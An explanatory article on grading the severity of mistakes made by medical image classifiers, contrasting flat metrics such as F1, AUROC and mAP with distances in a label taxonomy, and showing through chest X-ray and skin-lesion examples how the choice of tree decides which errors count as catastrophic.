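# Catastrophic abstraction errors: defining severe mistakes in medical classification by distance in a label taxonomy

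## Why F1 cannot tell a near miss from a dangerous confusion

Medical image classifiers are computer models that attach diagnostic labels to images such as chest X-rays or tissue slides. Researchers usually judge a model by how many of its labels are wrong, which doesn't measure how wrong each label is. Suppose an X-ray shows a broken rib. A model that reports osteopenia (low bone density) gives the wrong finding in the right part of the body. A model that reports a lung nodule, a small round spot that may need follow-up for cancer, points the doctor to the wrong organ.

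One way to separate near misses from dangerous confusions is to arrange the labels in a tree from general to specific and grade each mistake by the distance between the true and predicted labels. In *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies*, Schaper, Di Folco and colleagues (2026) named the extreme case a catastrophic abstraction error, in which the predicted and true labels share only the root of the tree. They argued that flat metrics, which ignore the tree, hide such errors, and F1 is their main example. Their argument is sound, but it is usually worded slightly too strongly.

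### The labels and the tree

A taxonomy is a tree of labels. The root covers everything, each step down from a parent to a child narrows the meaning, and the most specific labels are the leaves. The taxonomy that Schaper and colleagues used has 117 nodes. They built it on the labels of a public collection of 4,555 chest X-ray studies from one Spanish hospital, described by Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *PadChest-GR*. A much smaller tree, modelled on theirs and meant only for illustration, is enough for working examples:

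- Chest X-ray findings (root)
  - Thoracic structural abnormalities
    - Skeletal abnormalities
      - Fracture
      - Osteopenia
  - Pulmonary and pleural diseases
    - Pulmonary patterns
      - Nodule
      - Hyperinflated lung (lungs that hold too much air)
    - Pleural findings
      - Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung)

A top-level branch is everything below one child of the root, and this tree has two. The lowest common ancestor of two labels is the most specific node above both. For fracture and osteopenia it is "skeletal abnormalities". For nodule and pleural effusion it is "pulmonary and pleural diseases", one level higher. For fracture and nodule it is the root. Calling a fracture osteopenia is therefore a within-branch error, and calling it a nodule is a cross-branch error.

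In a multi-class task, each image has exactly one true label, and the model picks one. In a multi-label task, an image can have several true labels, and the model decides yes or no for each. Chest X-rays are naturally multi-label. Coelho de Castro and colleagues counted an average of 2.27 positive findings per abnormal study, and 246 studies had five or more. Most examples below start with one label per image because the arithmetic is easier to follow.

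### From scores to labels

Most models produce a score for each label, and a separate rule turns the scores into predicted labels. In a multi-class task, the rule is normally to pick the label with the highest score. In a multi-label task, the rule is to report every label whose score exceeds a decision threshold.

Schaper and colleagues studied vision-language models, which learn from paired images and text, place both in one shared numerical space, and score how well an image matches a description. In zero-shot classification, a user writes a short description of each finding and sees which ones best match the image, with no training on that particular task. This is attractive in medicine because collecting labelled examples of rare findings is slow.

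The paper's opening figure shows an X-ray of a fracture that the model scores 0.17 for fracture, 0.09 for osteopenia and 0.62 for nodule. With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts only a nodule. With a threshold of 0.15 it predicts nodule and fracture, and with 0.05 it predicts all three. The model and the image are the same each time, so the kind of error depends partly on a threshold that somebody chose afterwards.

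Four counts describe the outcome for any one label. A true positive is an image that has the label and for which the model reports it. A false positive is a report of a label that the image does not have, a false negative is a label that the model missed, and a true negative is a correct silence. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the standard formulas built on these counts. Precision is the share of reported labels that are right, and recall is the share of true labels that the model found:

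$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

For the fracture image, counting just those three labels, F1 is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 (one false positive and one false negative). It rises to 0.67 at 0.15, then falls to 0.5 at 0.05, where osteopenia becomes a second false positive alongside nodule. F1 penalizes osteopenia and nodule equally, although osteopenia is next to fracture in the tree and nodule is as far from it as possible.

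There are two ways to compute a single F1 score across many labels. Micro F1 adds up the counts over all labels and applies the formula once. Macro F1 applies the formula to each label and averages the results, so every label has equal weight, however rare. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, 100 images fall into classes of 50, 30 and 20, and the model gets 80 right. Micro F1 is 80.0%, but macro F1 is 75.7% because the model finds only half of the smallest class.

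Even "macro F1" can refer to two different formulas, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. The first averages the labels' separate F1 scores. The second averages precision and recall over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. On the 100-image example, the second formula gives 77.2%, a small difference from the first formula's result but larger than the improvements many papers report. The figures below use the first formula.

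### Ten fractures and two classifiers

Two classifiers label the same ten X-rays, each of which shows a fracture and nothing else. Both get the same seven right, but classifier A calls the other three osteopenia and classifier B calls them nodule. Each has 7 true positives, 3 false positives and 3 false negatives, so each has a micro F1 of 14/20, or 0.7. Accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly, is also 0.7. Micro F1 and accuracy are always equal in single-label tasks, as Baygin and colleagues explain, because every error adds exactly one false positive and one false negative.

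Schaper and colleagues write that F1 cannot tell a near miss from a dangerous confusion because it weights "all false positives equally". This is exactly true of micro F1, where an extra false positive adds one to the denominator whichever label it belongs to, but it is not true of macro F1, the flat baseline in their experiments.

To see why, we can add the ten fractures to a larger test set with realistic frequencies. PadChest-GR has 13 images labelled osteopenia, 89 labelled nodule, 208 labelled pleural effusion and 22 labelled hyperinflated lung. If each of those images had only one label and both classifiers got all of them right, the three misread fractures would still be the only errors. Classifier A misreads them as osteopenia, whose F1 drops to 26/29, or 0.897. Classifier B misreads them as nodule, whose F1 drops only to 178/181, or 0.983. Averaged over the five labels, F1 is 0.944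 for A and 0.961 for B.

So macro F1 does distinguish the two classifiers, and it prefers the one that mistakes broken bones for lung nodules. The cause is frequency alone. Exchange the two counts, so that osteopenia has 89 images and nodule has 13, and the ranking reverses while the mistakes stay the same. (The second macro formula gives 0.951 and 0.966 with the original counts, which is the same order.)

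The penalty for a false report also depends on how well the model already does on that label. If a model finds none of the true osteopenia cases, its F1 for osteopenia is zero, and further false osteopenia reports cannot lower it. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) analyses threshold tuning for a rare label that the classifier cannot recognise at all. Macro F1 is then highest if the model reports the label on every image, and micro F1 is highest if the model never reports it. A team that tunes thresholds for macro F1 can therefore end up with rare labels reported on images from every branch of the taxonomy.

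Macro F1 does not measure distance in the taxonomy, even when the classes are balanced. Suppose a test set has forty images, ten each of fracture, osteopenia, nodule and hyperinflated lung. Classifier A confuses fracture with osteopenia, and nodule with hyperinflated lung, three times in each direction. Classifier B confuses fracture with nodule, and osteopenia with hyperinflated lung, also three times in each direction. All twelve of A's errors stay within a branch of the taxonomy, while all twelve of B's cross to the other branch. Yet for both classifiers, each label has 7 true positives, 3 false positives and 3 false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are 0.7 for every label.

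| Test images | Score | Classifier A (errors within a branch) | Classifier B (errors across branches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fractures | Micro F1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 342 images, nodule common and osteopenia rare | Micro F1 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 342 images, nodule common and osteopenia rare | Macro F1 | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| 342 images, osteopenia common and nodule rare | Macro F1 | 0.961 | 0.944 |
| 40 images, balanced | Micro and macro F1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

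The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of images that have the label plus the number of times the model reports it. F1 for a label therefore depends on three totals: how many images have it, how many times the model reports it, and how many of those reports are right. It does not depend on which label the model reported in place of the correct one. The confusion matrix, a table with the true labels as rows and the predicted labels as columns, records this, but F1 uses only its diagonal and its row and column sums. Baygin and colleagues recommend publishing the full matrix in biomedical work because different confusions can have different consequences. In multi-label data, even the matrix needs extra conventions. If an image has three true labels and the model reports a wrong one, it is not obvious which true label to pair it with.

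### Accuracy, top-k accuracy and AUROC

Other flat metrics have the same limitation. Accuracy only measures whether each image is labeled correctly. Top-k accuracy counts an image as right if the true label is among the k highest scores. Suppose fracture came second on the three images that A and B misread. Both then have a top-2 accuracy of 1.0, or 0.7 if fracture came lower on all three, regardless of whether osteopenia or nodule came first.

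AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. For one label, it is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. For fracture, all images without the label are pooled together, so an osteopenia image that outscores a fracture image counts as one misordered pair, just as a nodule image would.

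Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on how common the positive class is. Baygin and colleagues constructed two groups of patients with identical score distributions, one with 100 positives and 100 negatives and the other with 100 positives and 1,900 negatives. AUROC is 0.934 in both groups, but F1 at the same threshold falls from 79.1% in the first to 55.7% in the second. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, falls from 0.918 to 0.463. Debates over which of these metrics to use are mostly about frequency, and none of the metrics accounts for distance in the label taxonomy.

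### What a current benchmark ranks by

CXR-LT is a series of public competitions on chest X-rays with many rare findings. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition. In the first task, teams trained models on 142,928 images with labels taken from radiology reports, and had to detect 30 findings in 1,400 images that radiologists had reviewed. In the second, a zero-shot task, they had to detect six more findings for which the organisers gave no training labels.

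The organisers ranked teams by macro-averaged mean average precision (mAP). For each finding, one sorts the images by score and averages the precision at the rank of each image that truly has the finding. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all findings. The leaderboard also lists AUROC, F1, precision, recall and a measure of how reliable the predicted probabilities are, but only to break ties, and none of these metrics uses a taxonomy.

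The organisers chose mAP over AUROC because the large number of negative images can make AUROC misleading when findings are rare. The winning team's paper, *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), also defends mAP because it weights all labels equally. But equal weighting lets a few images of a rare finding shift the overall score, as the published results show. The winner of the first task scored 0.585 and the runner-up 0.483. Two of the 30 findings, emphysema and hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung), account for about six-tenths of that gap. On hydropneumothorax, the winner had a perfect 1.000 and the runner-up 0.013, but PadChest-GR, from which the organisers drew the test images, contains just two images with that finding. The winner may well be the better model, but a good part of its lead depends on how the models ranked one or two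 X-rays.

F1 also depends on the threshold, which the challenge fixed at 0.5 for every finding, according to the organisers' shorter paper, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The third-placed team had an mAP of 0.460 and the best F1, 0.450, against the winner's 0.352. In the zero-shot task, the winner's mAP was 0.432 but its F1 was only 0.118, because at that threshold it found about a tenth of the true labels.

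The benchmark's first task would score classifier A, the near miss, above classifier B, but only because of how the organisers divided the label list. Fracture, nodule, hyperinflated lung and pleural effusion are all among the 30 findings of the first task, but osteopenia is one of the six in the second. If classifier A entered the first task, there would be no column for its three osteopenia reports, so the organisers would record three missed fractures and no false positives. For classifier B, they would record three missed fractures and three false nodules.

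PadChest, the larger collection behind PadChest-GR, organises 174 findings into a hierarchical taxonomy, but the organisers mapped those labels to a flat list. This is ordinary practice in the field. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022, who cited common practice as the reason for their choice of metrics in 24% of cases.

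The previous edition, *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), did take one step toward clinical severity by listing the false-negative rate for critical findings next to the usual scores. That rate gives some labels more weight than others but treats all confusions of a given label alike. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for choosing metrics in image analysis, distinguishes weighting a class, which affects everything that involves the class, from weighting a confusion, which affects a single cell of the confusion matrix. If fracture were on the critical list, A and B would both have a false-negative rate of 0.3, and the three wrong labels would still not affect it.

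## Choosing the taxonomy, which decides what counts as severe

Fracture and nodule share only the root of the example tree because it puts the skeleton and the lungs in separate branches. A different tree could put both findings in the same branch, and classifier B's three mistakes would no longer be cross-branch errors, even though the model and the X-rays are the same. So anyone who wants to count severe errors has to choose a tree first, and most of the available trees were built for other purposes.

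### Where the trees come from

The World Health Organization publishes the best-known tree of diagnoses, the International Classification of Diseases. Its tenth revision, ICD-10, has four levels, which *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses to grade lists of possible diagnoses written by language models. For influenza, the chapter is J00–J99 (diseases of the respiratory system), the section is J09–J18 (influenza and pneumonia), the category is J11 (influenza, virus not identified), and the subcategory J11.1 adds the kind of symptoms.

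ICD-10 is designed for counting, so every entry has exactly one parent. This lets people count and compare categories without counting anything twice, as SNOMED International's glossary explains under *statistical classification*.

The Radiological Society of North America built RadLex, a vocabulary of radiology terms, for indexing and retrieving radiology material. It covers anatomy and procedures as well as findings, so an evaluator would have to pick out the findings first. Schaper and colleagues mention RadLex and ICD-10 as sources of hierarchical structure but used neither.

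They used the labels of PadChest-GR, which descend from a larger tree in *PadChest*. To label more than 160,000 chest X-rays from their radiology reports, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) arranged 174 findings, 19 differential diagnoses and 104 body locations hierarchically and linked each label to a standard medical vocabulary. They deliberately separated findings from diagnoses because, they argue, a finding is fully visible on the image, while a diagnosis such as pneumonia also depends on laboratory tests, symptoms and the physical examination.

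Coelho de Castro and colleagues found this tree too fine-grained for their smaller dataset, so they worked with a consultant radiologist to group the findings by hand into 24 categories. They did this for stratified sampling, to keep the common kinds of finding in the right proportions. They ignored diagnoses such as pneumonia and put anything rarer than 1% into "Other", which grouped pneumothorax (air around the lung, sometimes an emergency) with breast implants and obesity. This does no harm in sampling, but it would be an odd way to measure how bad a mistake is.

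In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) at Stanford had a radiologist review 1,000 reports, then chose 14 labels based on how common and clinically important they were. They included pneumonia even though they regarded it as a clinical diagnosis. *Severity of error in hierarchical datasets* (Srivastava and Mishra, 2023) measures the severity of errors on a tree of these labels. The tree puts pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in the same branch, so confusing them is a minor error. PadChest lists pneumonia as a diagnosis and consolidation as a finding. Joining its two lists as separate branches under one root would make the same confusion as severe as possible.

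Using a taxonomy made elsewhere also requires mapping the model's output to the taxonomy's nodes. The 22 language models that Lim and colleagues tested produced 4,905 different wordings, which an automatic pipeline reduced to 1,507 ICD-10 codes. The pipeline correctly coded 94 of 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand. The other seven codes all had the correct parent, so none of them would have created or hidden a cross-chapter error. Another mapping might make mistakes that cross chapters, so it needs a similar check.

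### One parent or several

Suppose a patient has chest pain and is coughing up blood. The doctor may have to consider all four of these:

| Diagnosis | ICD-10 category | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | J18 | Diseases of the respiratory system |
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | A15 | Infectious and parasitic diseases |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) | I26 | Diseases of the circulatory system |
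| Lung cancer | C34 | Neoplasms (tumours) |

Any two of the four diagnoses share only the root. If the truth is pneumonia, then tuberculosis gets the same grade as migraine, which is in the chapter on the nervous system. Lim and colleagues use migraine as their example of a distant error for a patient with influenza. On a chest X-ray, pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung cancer often appear as consolidation, a cavity or a mass. A tree of findings organised by body region would keep these findings together because they are all in the lung.

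Lim and colleagues defend ICD-10 because conditions in one branch typically share an organ system, a disease mechanism or a cause. But different chapters use different principles. ICD-10 files influenza by organ and tuberculosis of the lungs by cause, although both are infections. SNOMED International says a single-parent system forces "arbitrary decisions" when an entry naturally belongs under two parents. Its example is bacterial pneumonia, which ICD-10 can list as a lung disorder or an infectious disorder, but not both.

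The PadChest-GR groups have the same problem. Vertebral compression (a collapsed vertebra) is under "vertebral degenerative changes", while vertebral fracture is under "fracture". Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) is under "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and not with the other effusions. Each placement is defensible. Fluid around the heart, for example, makes the heart's outline look bigger. But a tree with one parent per label can represent only one kind of similarity.

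SNOMED International also maintains SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records in which an entry can have several parents. For example, bacterial pneumonia is under both lung disorder and infectious disorder. This fixes the arbitrary placement but complicates the grading. Two labels can now have several lowest common ancestors, and the top-level branches overlap, so the definition of a catastrophic abstraction error needs a further rule for what counts as "disjoint branches". The natural rule is to call two labels cross-branch only if they share no top-level branch. Under that rule, an extra parent can make a mistake look milder but never worse. Bacterial pneumonia would share a branch with asthma, which seems right, but also with malaria, which seems less right.

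### Labels at the leaves or at every node

Srivastava and Mishra distinguish two kinds of label tree. In the first, only the leaves are labels and the nodes above them are just groups, as is usual in collections of everyday photographs. In the second, every node can be a label, except possibly the root. They consider this kind more common in medicine, and their main example is CheXpert, where "lung opacity" (any abnormally white area in the lung) is a label and so is the more specific "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue) beneath it.

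When every node is a label, a prediction can be correct but vague. Suppose an image shows atelectasis and the model predicts lung opacity. The lowest common ancestor of the two labels is lung opacity itself, so the prediction is on the correct branch but less specific than the true label. Whether that is an error depends on whether a true child label also makes its parent true, and the data don't always show this. The CheXpert labelling program searches each report for phrases that match each label and leaves a label blank if it finds none, so a report that mentions only atelectasis can leave lung opacity blank. An evaluator who treats blanks as negative will then count the vague prediction as a false positive.

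A related problem in PadChest-GR is that some names refer to both a group and a label inside it. The label "fracture" applies to one image, but the group "fracture" also contains rib, collarbone, upper-arm and vertebral fractures, and the image counts of its labels add up to 157. Two teams reporting results for "fracture" on this dataset could therefore be describing almost entirely different images.

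### Melanoma and nevus in four trees

Skin lesions show how much the top of the taxonomy matters. A nevus is an ordinary mole and a melanoma is a dangerous cancer, but both arise from pigment cells (melanocytes). Most people would want a severity measure to catch a missed melanoma.

*DERM12345* (Yilmaz, Pekcan Yasar and colleagues, 2024) organizes 12,345 magnified skin images into a tree meant to guide their use in developing and testing AI. The top level classifies lesions both as melanocytic or not and as benign, indeterminate or malignant, which gives five super classes. These divide into 15 main classes and 40 subclasses. Nevi are in "melanocytic benign" and melanomas are in "melanocytic malignant", so confusing them crosses a top-level branch. This holds only because the tree combines the two distinctions into one level. If the melanocytic distinction had its own level above the other,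 melanomas and nevi would share the melanocytic branch, and confusing them would be a within-branch error.

*A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) uses a tree of 74 conditions, called MMT-74, whose major categories mix cell type with risk. Melanoma is under "Skin Cancer and High-Risk Lesions", while nevi are under "Melanocytic Lesions", even though melanoma is also melanocytic. Confusing melanoma with a nevus therefore again crosses top-level branches. Confusing melanoma with basal cell carcinoma, a much less dangerous skin cancer, stays within one top-level branch in MMT-74 but crosses branches at that level in DERM12345.

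The World Health Organization's classification of melanocytic tumours gives the opposite result, grouping a mole with the cancer it can turn into. According to *Molecular pathology in the diagnosis of cutaneous melanoma*, it sorts these tumours by accumulated sun damage and by the genetic changes that lead to melanoma. This gives nine pathways, several of which start from a kind of nevus and end in a kind of melanoma. The grouping makes sense for a classification based on how a cancer develops.

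*Melan-Dx* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this classification to arrange 2,893 microscope images into nine top-level classes and 44 categories. The largest class, tumours of intermittently sun-exposed skin, contains 699 images of low-sun-damage melanoma, 242 of dysplastic (atypical) nevus and 172 of ordinary nevi. Confusing these with one another is a within-branch error. So is confusing a Spitz nevus with a Spitz melanoma, since both are in the class of Spitz tumours. Mistaking a lentigo maligna melanoma for a low-sun-damage melanoma counts as a worse, cross-branch error, even though both are melanomas, because lentigo maligna melanoma is in the class for chronically sun-exposed skin.

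Yao and colleagues justify their hierarchical score by saying that errors across major categories matter more than errors within a family, and they give confusing melanoma with a benign lesion as an example of a major error. But in the tree they used, the most common version of that error stays within one major category. For their binary test of melanoma against everything else, they sensibly regrouped the labels with a different scheme, MPATH-Dx.

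| Tree and top level | Melanoma and ordinary nevus | Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma | Two kinds of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM12345, five super classes | Different branches | Different branches | Same branch |
| DERM12345, melanocytic or not | Same branch | Different branches | Same branch |
| MMT-74, major categories | Different branches | Same branch | Same branch |
| WHO melanocytic classes, as in *Melan-Dx* | Same branch for the commonest types | Not in the tree | Sometimes different |
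| ICD-10 chapters | Same branch | Same branch | Same branch |

ICD-10 is in the last row because it puts benign and malignant tumours in the same chapter. A researcher who graded skin diagnoses by chapter would find no severe errors among these lesions.

Papers that name the same tree may not be using the same version of it. A preprint of the skin dataset, *DERM12345* (2024), had 38 subclasses and put dermatofibroma, a harmless skin lump, under "skin appendages". The final version has 40 subclasses and puts it under "fibro-histiocytic". Dermatofibroma is the only benign lesion in its main class in both versions, so the distances are unaffected, but a script that looks up nodes by name would fail. Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H2EDL*, describe the DERM12345 tree as having four levels with a four-way choice at the top, whereas Yilmaz and colleagues describe three levels and five super classes.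 Liu and Zhuang don't name their four classes, although they trace 70–74% of their models' errors to that choice.

### Moving the cut without touching the model

Schaper and colleagues added three abstract parent categories to the PadChest-GR hierarchy, bringing it to 117 nodes. These hand-made categories largely determine what the paper counts as catastrophic, but it doesn't report that radiologists reviewed them. The paper names only the two that head the branches of the example tree, and the complete tree is in an online repository.

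The ten fractures from the previous section show how much the choice of taxonomy can matter. Classifier A calls three of them osteopenia, and classifier B calls the same three nodule. With one label per image, every error that crosses branches is a catastrophic abstraction error. The table gives both classifiers' catastrophic error rates under four ways of grouping the same five findings.

| Top-level branches | Classifier A | Classifier B |
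|---|---|---|
| Each of the five findings is its own branch | 30% | 30% |
| Skeleton; lungs and pleura (the example tree) | 0% | 30% |
| Localised findings (fracture, nodule, pleural effusion); diffuse findings (osteopenia, hyperinflated lung) | 30% | 0% |
| All five in one branch, "chest findings"; medical devices in another | 0% | 0% |

None of these trees is absurd. Placing the 24 PadChest-GR groups directly under a root gives roughly the first tree, since fracture and osteopenia are separate groups. The third would suit a study of where findings appear on the image. Coelho de Castro and colleagues report that their radiologists often drew no box around diffuse findings, and osteopenia has one box across 13 images.

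The last row is the example tree with its two branches merged. Merging branches can never raise the catastrophic error rate. Any two labels in different branches after the merger were also in different branches before it, so no new cross-branch errors can appear, and some old ones may disappear. The same argument holds for sets of labels. Conversely, splitting a branch can never lower the rate. A team that wants a low rate can therefore get one by making the top of its tree coarser.

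Rates from trees with different numbers of branches are also not comparable. A model that guesses at random among equally common branches picks the wrong one two times in three if there are three branches, and 23 times in 24 if there are 24. A rate of 20% is therefore more impressive with 24 branches than with three.

### "No finding" and other labels directly under the root

In the CheXpert tree that Srivastava and Mishra used, "no finding", "fracture" and "support devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) are directly under the root and have no children, so the only ancestor they share with any other label is the root. The maximum severity of a single wrong label in this tree is 2, and these three labels had average severities close to 2 for every model.

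Srivastava and Mishra suggest that this may be because the lower-level labels have many more images, which draws predictions towards them. That may affect how often the errors happen, but the tree alone explains their grade. Like any childless label directly under the root, fracture has no near neighbours, so every error on it gets the maximum score of 2. A better model would make fewer of these errors, but each would still score 2.

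"No finding" matters most because normal images are common, making up 32% of PadChest-GR. Schaper and colleagues do not say where "no finding" belongs in their tree or how normal studies enter the error rate, and there are at least three reasonable ways to handle them. Suppose a model reads 100 studies with the PadChest-GR mix, 32 normal and 68 abnormal. It reports only findings from the wrong branch on 7 of the abnormal studies, nothing on another 5, and some finding on 8 of the normal ones.

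- If "no finding" is its own branch, all 20 of these are catastrophic, and the rate is 20%.
- If "no finding" is not in the tree, a normal study has no branch to be wrong about. Only the 7 count, and the rate is 7%.
- If the evaluator drops the normal studies altogether, the rate is 7 out of 68, or 10.3%.

The first option also gives a missed disease and a false alarm the same grade, which few clinicians would accept. The second ignores both.

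Datasets also disagree about what counts as a normal image. In CheXpert, "no finding" means that the report mentions no disease as present or possible, and support devices do not count as disease. An otherwise clear X-ray with a pacemaker is therefore both "no finding" and "support devices", which are in different branches. In PadChest-GR, a pacemaker is a positive finding, so the same X-ray would be abnormal. CheXpert's "no finding" label is also less reliable than its other labels. When Irvin and colleagues compared their labelling program with radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports, its F1 for detecting mentions was 0.769 for "no finding", the lowest of the 14 labels, against an average of 0.948.

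### What to settle and record before scoring

All of these choices are easier to make honestly before anyone has seen the model's errors. A team should write down:

- The tree itself, as a file with a version or date. A name such as "DERM12345" or "the PadChest-GR taxonomy" is not enough.
- The top-level branches by name, who chose them and on what principle (organ, cause, risk or appearance). If the purpose is to catch missed melanomas, it is worth checking by hand that melanoma and nevus are in different branches.
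- Which nodes are labels, and whether a true label makes its ancestors true as well.
- What happens to a label with two natural parents. If the tree allows only one parent, the team should list the placements that a clinician might dispute.
- Where "no finding", devices and childless labels under the root belong, and whether normal cases are in the denominator.
- How the model's outputs map to nodes, with an error rate for the mapping if a program does it.

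It also helps to compute the catastrophic error rate again with a different but defensible top level. If two models swap places, as A and B do in the second and third rows of the table of cuts, their ranking depends on the choice of tree, and the team should report both results.

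## Grading one mistake and averaging the grades

After choosing a label tree, a team still needs to grade each wrong label and combine the grades into a score for the whole model. Both steps are simplest in a single-label task.

### Height, path length and information

The usual grade for a mistake is the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted labels. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) defines a node's height as the number of edges between it and the furthest leaf below it. In the example tree, "skeletal abnormalities" is one edge above its leaves, so calling a fracture osteopenia gets a grade of 1. Calling a nodule a pleural effusion gets 2, and calling a fracture a nodule gets 3, the height of the root. A correct label gets 0.

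Path length counts the edges from the true label up to the common ancestor and down to the predicted label. For the same three mistakes, it is 2, 4 and 6. Every finding in the example tree is three edges below the root, so path length is always twice the height and a team can use either. The choice matters in an uneven tree.

The taxonomy of Schaper and colleagues has a more specific finding, "signs of air trapping", under hyperinflated lung. If a team adds that label to the example tree, the furthest leaf is four edges below the root, so calling a fracture a nodule gets a grade of 4 instead of 3, even though fractures, nodules and the model are unchanged. Calling a fracture osteopenia still gets 1, so the gap between the near miss and the cross-branch error widens. Path lengths between the original five findings stay the same.

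Path length has a different weakness. "Thoracic structural abnormalities" has only one child, "skeletal abnormalities", so someone might simplify the tree by deleting the child and attaching fracture and osteopenia directly to the parent. That would shorten the path from fracture to nodule from 6 to 5 but leave the height at 3.

Papers also define height differently. In *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) measure the shortest distance from a label up to the common ancestor, so the nodule-for-fracture error would stay at 3 after the new label is added. Dividing every height by the height of the whole tree keeps a cross-branch error at 1, but the new label then makes the near miss look milder, lowering it from 0.33 to 0.25.

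Information-based distances do not count edges at all. The Jiang–Conrath distance, which comes from research on word meanings, uses how often each label occurs. If $p(c)$ is the share of cases at or below node $c$, the information in $c$ is $IC(c) = -\log_2 p(c)$. Rare labels carry more information, and the root carries none. The distance between two labels is

$$d(a,b) = IC(a) + IC(b) - 2\,IC(\mathrm{LCA}(a,b))$$

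In the 342-image test set from the F1 comparison, fracture (10 images) carries $\log_2(342/10)$, or 5.1 bits, and nodule (89 images) carries 1.9 bits. Their only common ancestor is the root, so the distance between them is the sum, 7.0 bits.

| Mistake | Lowest common ancestor | Height | Path length | Height after adding "signs of air trapping" | Jiang–Conrath distance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
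| Fracture called osteopenia | Skeletal abnormalities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Nodule called hyperinflated lung | Pulmonary patterns | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Nodule called pleural effusion | Pulmonary and pleural diseases | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Fracture called nodule | Root | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7.0 |

The extra label under hyperinflated lung does not affect the last column, because the same images fall under each of the other nodes as before. But the Jiang–Conrath distance depends on label frequency, the same dependence that distorts macro F1. If osteopenia had 89 images and nodule 13, the distance between fracture and nodule would be 9.8 bits instead of 7.0. Even with the original counts, the distance from nodule to hyperinflated lung is slightly larger than the distance to effusion, although effusion is further away in the tree. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*,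 tried the Jiang–Conrath distance on everyday photographs, saw no meaningful difference from height, and kept height. Height is a reasonable choice for medicine too, provided the team publishes the tree.

All three grades are symmetric, so calling a fracture osteopenia gets the same grade as calling osteopenia a fracture. The scale of the first two also depends on how finely the tree is divided. *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2026) uses three levels, with 9 regions, 17 sub-regions and 28 findings. *MAPLE* (2026), a method for classifying images at several levels at once, arranges 32 chest X-ray labels from PadChest in six levels. An average height of 2.5 would be close to the maximum in the three-level tree and about the middle of the range in the six-level one.

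### Two averages that rank models in opposite orders

Suppose three models each label the same 1,000 X-rays. Model P makes 50 errors at height 3 and 50 at height 1. Model Q makes the same errors plus 100 more at height 1. Model R makes 60 errors, all at height 3.

| Model | Errors | Cross-branch errors | Sum of heights | Mean height over mistakes | Mean height over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
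| P | 100 | 50 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Q | 200 | 50 | 300 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 180 | 3.0 | 0.18 |

The mean over mistakes ranks Q best and R worst, while the mean over all cases ranks R best and Q worst. P and Q tie on the count of cross-branch errors, and R is worst.

The mean over mistakes gives a plainly wrong result for Q, because Q makes every error that P makes and 100 more. P and R are harder to compare. R makes ten more cross-branch errors than P and 50 fewer near misses, so R is the better model only if one cross-branch error is less bad than five near misses. Averaging heights counts one cross-branch error as three near misses, only because the root of this tree is three edges above its leaves.

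The number of near misses that count as much as one severe mistake depends on the tree. Suppose all of P's near misses confuse fracture with osteopenia, and the team adds finer lung labels until the root has height 6. P's mean over all cases is then 0.35 and R's is 0.36, so P ranks ahead of R, although neither model's answers have changed.

Bertinetto and colleagues advise reading height on a logarithmic scale, because the number of labels under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height. Karthik and colleagues point out that each extra level of a full binary tree doubles the number of leaves. An ancestor at height 1 then covers two labels and one at height 3 covers eight, so a cross-branch error would count as four near misses instead of three, though neither number is derived from patient outcomes.

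### The dispute over which average to use

The debate over these averages took place outside medicine. ImageNet, a photograph collection that shaped modern image recognition, takes its labels from a tree of word meanings, and its creators proposed measuring error by the height of the lowest common ancestor. The organisers of its annual competition later dropped the hierarchical score because it ranked entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error.

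The reason is arithmetic. The mean over all cases equals the error rate multiplied by the mean over mistakes:

$$\text{mean over all cases} = \frac{\text{mistakes}}{\text{cases}} \times \text{mean over mistakes}$$

If a typical mistake is about equally severe for every model, the mean severity over all cases is roughly proportional to the error rate. Bertinetto and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet. Across well-known network designs, the number of errors had fallen sharply, but the distribution of their severities had barely changed. In their own experiments, mean severity over all cases followed top-1 error almost perfectly.

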